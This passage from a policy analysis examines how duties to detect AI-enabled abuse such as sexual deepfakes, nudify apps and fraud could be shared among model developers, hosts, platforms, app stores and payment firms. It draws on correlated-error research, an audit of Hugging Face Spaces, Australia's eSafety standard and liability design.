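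The argument for giving several parties the duty is that each sees different evidence, so one may catch abuse that another missed. This helps less if they tend to miss the same things.

### Three detectors

Suppose an app maker catches 60% of the attempts to make and spread a sexual deepfake, the model developer catches 50% and the platform catches 40%. (The figures are invented.) If the detectors are independent, so that a miss by one doesn't change the chance of a miss by another, the share that gets past all three is

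0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.12

Together they miss 12%, while the app maker alone would miss 40%.

Real detectors are unlikely to be independent. Say that none of the three can recognise 30% of the cases, perhaps because abusers have found a kind of picture that no current software flags. If each detector keeps its overall success rate, it must be catching 6/7, 5/7 or 4/7 of the remaining cases, and the share that all three miss becomes

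0.3 + 0.7 × (1/7 × 2/7 × 3/7) ≈ 0.31

In the worst case, the developer and the platform catch only cases that the app maker also catches, so the three together miss 40%, the same share the app maker would miss alone.

Companies may also try less hard if they know others are looking for abuse. If each success rate falls by half, to 30%, 25% and 20%, the three detectors together miss 42% of abuse (0.7 × 0.75 × 0.8), even if they are independent. That is slightly more than the app maker would miss alone at full effort. Using several detectors also produces more false positives. Three detectors that each wrongly flag 0.1% of lawful requests will together flag nearly 0.3%, unless their mistakes overlap.

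Research suggests that language models share blind spots. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models judge the same 1,000 items and estimated that the panel was worth about two independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models, and among models with the same developer or underlying design. Neither study tested abuse detectors, but if a law led every company to buy the same good classifier, the result could easily be closer to 31% than to 12%.

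Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models, provides some evidence that companies rely on each other to detect abuse. It also hosts "Spaces", small web apps that let anyone try a model in a browser. Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026), in *Unmoderated by Design*, collected up to 100 of the most popular Spaces for each of 14 tasks and had a language model read the code of those that produce images or video. Hugging Face's policy prohibits sexual content made without consent, but only 3% of these Spaces checked their output, and none checked the user's photo or instruction. Most of the underlying models they tested didn't prevent abuse either. Seven of the nine behind the most prominent image-editing Spaces undressed a computer-generated person at the first request. The audit can't show why so few Spaces had a filter, but this is what one would expect if each party left the job to another.

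Bouchaud and Semenzin also put up decoy image-editing Spaces that returned only an error message, and logged what people asked for. Of 1,081 requests in a week, 73% were sexual, and most of those were to undress or sexualise the person in the photo. About 50 concerned a minor. They call the 73% a lower bound because they hadn't advertised the Spaces as sexual. That is doubtful, because people with ordinary photos can use many better-known editors, and some people may have reworded their requests and tried again after getting the error. Even a much lower share would be a lot of abuse for a site with so few filters.

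Officials have noticed that it is unclear who was responsible. In a letter dated 30 July, the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress asked Hugging Face what the company, the Space's operator, the model's developer and any outside supplier each do to prevent misuse. MLex reports that the European Commission said it was also examining the findings.

### Two cases in which a duty would be empty

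In a hypothetical fraud, a scammer downloads an open-weight language model, runs it at home and uses it to write investment adverts and fake customer reviews in six languages. The scammer then buys ads on a social network, and the victims pay by bank transfer. In a second hypothetical case, a man describes an attack he is planning to a chatbot, but posts nothing and tells nobody else.

| Party | What it can see of the fraud | What it can see of the chat |
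|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Nothing after the download | Every message, if it runs the chatbot |
| Model hosting site | The model's files and description, and perhaps who downloaded it | Nothing |
| Cloud provider | Nothing, unless the scammer rents its computers | Its customer's traffic, but not normally the conversation |
| App store | Nothing | That somebody installed the app |
| Platform | The ads, the accounts behind them and the sites they link to | Nothing |
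| Bank or payment firm | The victims' payments | At most a subscription |
| Trusted flagger | Ads that are public or that victims report | Nothing |

A developer could not fulfil a duty to monitor for fraud because it receives no data from the scammer's computer. The hosting site has a little more information. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports more than 6,500 models there in July with tags such as "abliterated", meaning that somebody has removed the safeguards. But people also download such models to write violent fiction or test their own security, so a download is poor evidence of fraud. The platform and the bank are much better placed to detect it, because reaching victims and collecting their money both leave records, however the scammer wrote the ad.

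A duty on platforms or trusted flaggers would achieve nothing in the chat, where only the company running the chatbot could detect the plan. If the man uses another company's app built on the developer's model, both companies may see his words, but the app maker is more likely to know who he is, so it would be the better choice for a duty to report.

A law that gives the duty to only one party would therefore miss one of the two cases. The law could instead assign one party to each kind of abuse, such as platforms for fraudulent ads and chatbot companies for threats. But if the man runs an open-weight model at home, no company sees what he does with it, so giving any of them a duty to detect abuse would not help. His family or a gun seller might still notice something.

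Sexual images are somewhere in between. ISD describes users who follow online guides, download free tools and make the images on their own computers, which leaves platforms and payment companies with little to act on. If the student did this, nobody could detect the image unless the student shared it, in which case the social network could.

### Hosts, app stores and payment firms

Other service providers could carry the duty besides platforms, developers and accredited third parties. A nudification site, for example, needs a domain name, a host, a security certificate, and ways to attract visitors and take payment.

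Bot Mutiny's *Cloudflare, Google Serve Deepfake Abuse Sites* (2026) summarises a study by Morgan, Farid and Nightingale, who identified 88 sites hosting AI-made intimate images without consent. Five companies dominated the services behind the sites: Cloudflare, Google, Namecheap, WordPress and Proton Mail. Novaknown's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Helped Keep 38 Deepfake-Abuse Sites Running* (2026) adds that the study began with 400 web addresses and that 38 of the 88 sites were dedicated to such images. Google replied that it could not investigate without the specific domains. But three researchers found the sites in six weeks with keyword searches and free tools, so Google, which runs a search engine, could presumably have found them too.

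Losing a supplier doesn't always close a site. Cloudflare dropped Kiwi Farms, a forum known for organised harassment, in September 2022. *Cutting a Hydra's Head* (Yen, 2025) notes that Kiwi Farms stayed online in November 2025 when a Cloudflare outage made X and ChatGPT hard to reach. But ADL's *Bad Gateway* found that extremist sites can lose popularity immediately when a supplier drops them, and that some never recover. Losing most of its visitors might be enough to close a business that sells nudes for a dollar each.

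App stores have more control, since they review apps before listing them. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found 55 apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's App Store that could undress women in photos. People had downloaded them more than 705 million times, although many presumably wanted some other feature. Both stores removed most of them. ISD could still find nudify apps by searching for common terms in March, but found none in June. Keyword searches won't find a general photo editor that can also undress people, so a store would have to test it. British law currently requires social networks, but not app stores, to assess the risk of illegal content.

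Payment firms can cut off a site's income if they can identify the site. ISD found signs of Square on 39 of the 181 nudify sites it examined, Stripe on 25 and PayPal on 20, but didn't check whether the payments worked and saw no evidence that the companies knew. Some "pay by card" buttons settle in cryptocurrency. Other sites take Telegram Stars, a currency that users buy through Apple or Google, so the card company sees an app store purchase. One large site recruited people to collect payments through their personal accounts, advertising earnings of $1,000 to $5,000 a month.

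Courts may push payment firms to investigate their merchants more closely. Law360's *Visa Can't Escape Claims It Helped Monetize Child Porn* reports that a federal judge in California ruled in July that Visa must face claims that it knew about and profited from child sexual abuse material on Pornhub. The judge dismissed the claims against hedge funds that had lent money to Pornhub's parent company. The claims against Visa are unproven. Because they depend partly on what Visa knew, they could also make other payment firms wary of investigating their merchants.

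### Australia's standard

Australia already spreads the duty over several layers through the *Designated Internet Services* industry standard (2024) from eSafety, the country's online safety regulator. The standard took effect on 22 December 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented Online Safety Industry Standard 2024*.

A "high impact generative AI" service lets people generate pornography or material too extreme for Australian classification. It must automatically detect child sexual abuse material in its training data, users' prompts and its own output, an explicit duty that neither American law nor the DSA contains. It must also prevent its AI from producing child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material, test its models regularly and make their output distinguishable as AI-made. Services have an incentive to add good safeguards because they can leave the category if their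 controls make the risk "immaterial".

A "model distribution platform", such as Hugging Face, lets people upload models for others to use. It must have systems that effectively deter and disrupt the use of its service for child exploitation or pro-terror material. Its terms must require uploaders to take appropriate steps to keep their models from producing such material, and it must enforce those terms if it becomes aware that an uploader has broken them. It doesn't have to scan for known abuse images.

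The standard has two large gaps in a case like the classmate's. Its detection duties don't cover intimate images of adults or ordinary fraud. Even if the classmate were seventeen, most of the burden would fall on the app maker, and the company that supplied the model would probably have very little to do. The standard puts services that provide models for other businesses to integrate in its lowest-risk tier, where a provider mainly has to give the regulator documents on request and report certain changes.

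Action by Australia's regulator, eSafety, has had some results. In September 2025 it formally warned a British company whose three nudify services drew about 100,000 Australian visits a month and offered a "schoolgirl" option. By November the company had blocked Australian users. Hugging Face rewrote its terms to match the standard after eSafety raised concerns. It now risks penalties of up to A$49.5 million if it fails to enforce those terms.

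The three services later came back under a new owner with age checks. In May 2026 the regulator ordered another provider, an Argentina-based company that had ignored an earlier approach, to add age checks (eSafety, 2026). That provider's service and two related ones then withdrew. By June the seven most popular nudify services in Australia had all either left or taken steps to comply, according to eSafety's *Another three 'nudifying' services go dark in Australia*.

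However, the 2026 orders came under separate codes that keep children away from pornography. An adult student who passes an age check can still make a fake nude image of a classmate. The regulator also counts services and visits, not victims, and some users will have moved to other sites or disguised their location. The Australian record shows that a regulator can make foreign companies respond within weeks, but it is much weaker evidence that the companies detect more abuse.

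### Fingerprints, marks and warnings

Several companies can detect more abuse than one only if they share what they find. The most mature method is to share image fingerprints, short codes that are similar for similar pictures. But few companies use even the American list of known child abuse files. Harlan, Jo and Crockett (2026) call for shared infrastructure to detect and remove abusive images of adults across platforms. (Crockett has been a consultant to StopNCII.org, which runs a fingerprint list for such images.) Sharing also spreads mistakes, because one false report can get a lawful photo blocked on every service that uses the list.

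The app maker could also keep a fingerprint of each image its app makes. The social network could then send it the fingerprint of the classmate's image, and the app maker could find the student's account and any other nudes made with it. The app maker would have to keep fingerprints of innocent users' pictures too, so the law should limit how long it keeps them and who may search them.

An image generator can add a provenance mark, which shows where an image came from, by attaching a signed record to the file or hiding a pattern in the pixels. The record is easy to lose, since taking a screenshot loses it. Hidden patterns survive more editing, but someone who runs an open-weight model can often switch them off. A mark is therefore useful evidence that AI made an image, but an unmarked image may also be AI-made.

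The EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reports that negotiators postponed the requirement to 2 December 2026, although the Commission had proposed February 2027. The requirement was only days old in early December, so it is too soon to know how many companies comply or how often platforms can read the marks. It will probably work best on images from large companies' products, but those are not the images that most need tracing.

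Companies can also exchange warnings about accounts, web addresses and payment details. This suits fraud and nudify advertising, where the same operators repeat themselves. ISD found 3,674 accounts on X that had posted links to a single nudify tool more than 7,000 times in total, and hundreds of identical ads for another on Facebook and Instagram. A warning from one network could help the other, or the company hosting the tool. Australia's standard requires the largest services to invest in better detection every year, but it lists information sharing only as one example of how they might do so. Sharing is riskier when companies suspect someone of planning violence, because a person wrongly suspected by one company could lose several accounts at once. The Grok case also suggests that a company that has the information may not act on it.

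### Who pays when several companies fail

Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect the full amount from any company that is liable, and that company can then claim shares from the others. Suppose a court puts the victim's loss at $100,000 and finds the app maker 60% responsible, the platform 30% and the host 10%. If the app maker is abroad and never pays, the victim can still collect the full $100,000 from the platform. If each company owed only its own share, the victim would get $40,000 from the platform and the host combined.

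Joint liability is better for victims, but it can make a company that played a small part in the harm pay for nearly all of it. A host that might owe $100,000 when it is only 10% at fault has good reason to refuse every image app, including lawful ones.

Splitting the loss among several companies can weaken their incentive to prevent the harm. The check on uploaded photos described earlier costs $20,000 a year and prevents an expected loss of $50,000. If three companies each bore a third of that loss, each would save only about $16,700 by paying for the check, so none would pay for it alone.

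A defence for reasonable care avoids this problem, because a company that skipped the check can owe the full $50,000. But each company may say it reasonably relied on another's filter. Courts could prevent this by judging each company on what it could see and control itself, whatever the others had promised. In Australia, a provider accused of not enforcing its terms against a known breach must produce evidence of what it did, which is sensible because outsiders rarely have the records.

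Contracts can pass duties from one company to the next without a lawsuit. A developer could require the app maker to filter uploads and to send a code for each user, which would let the developer spot repeated attempts by one student. The developer could cut off an app maker that refused. This should work fairly well between companies that want to keep doing business with each other.

It works less well with anonymous people who upload models for free. Bouchaud and Semenzin found almost no filters on Hugging Face's popular Spaces about seven months after the company's new terms took effect. The audit didn't directly test those terms, which concern uploaded models and cover only child exploitation and terrorism. But a host that has to enforce its terms only once it knows of a breach can meet much of its obligation by changing its published terms, and has little reason to look for breaches.
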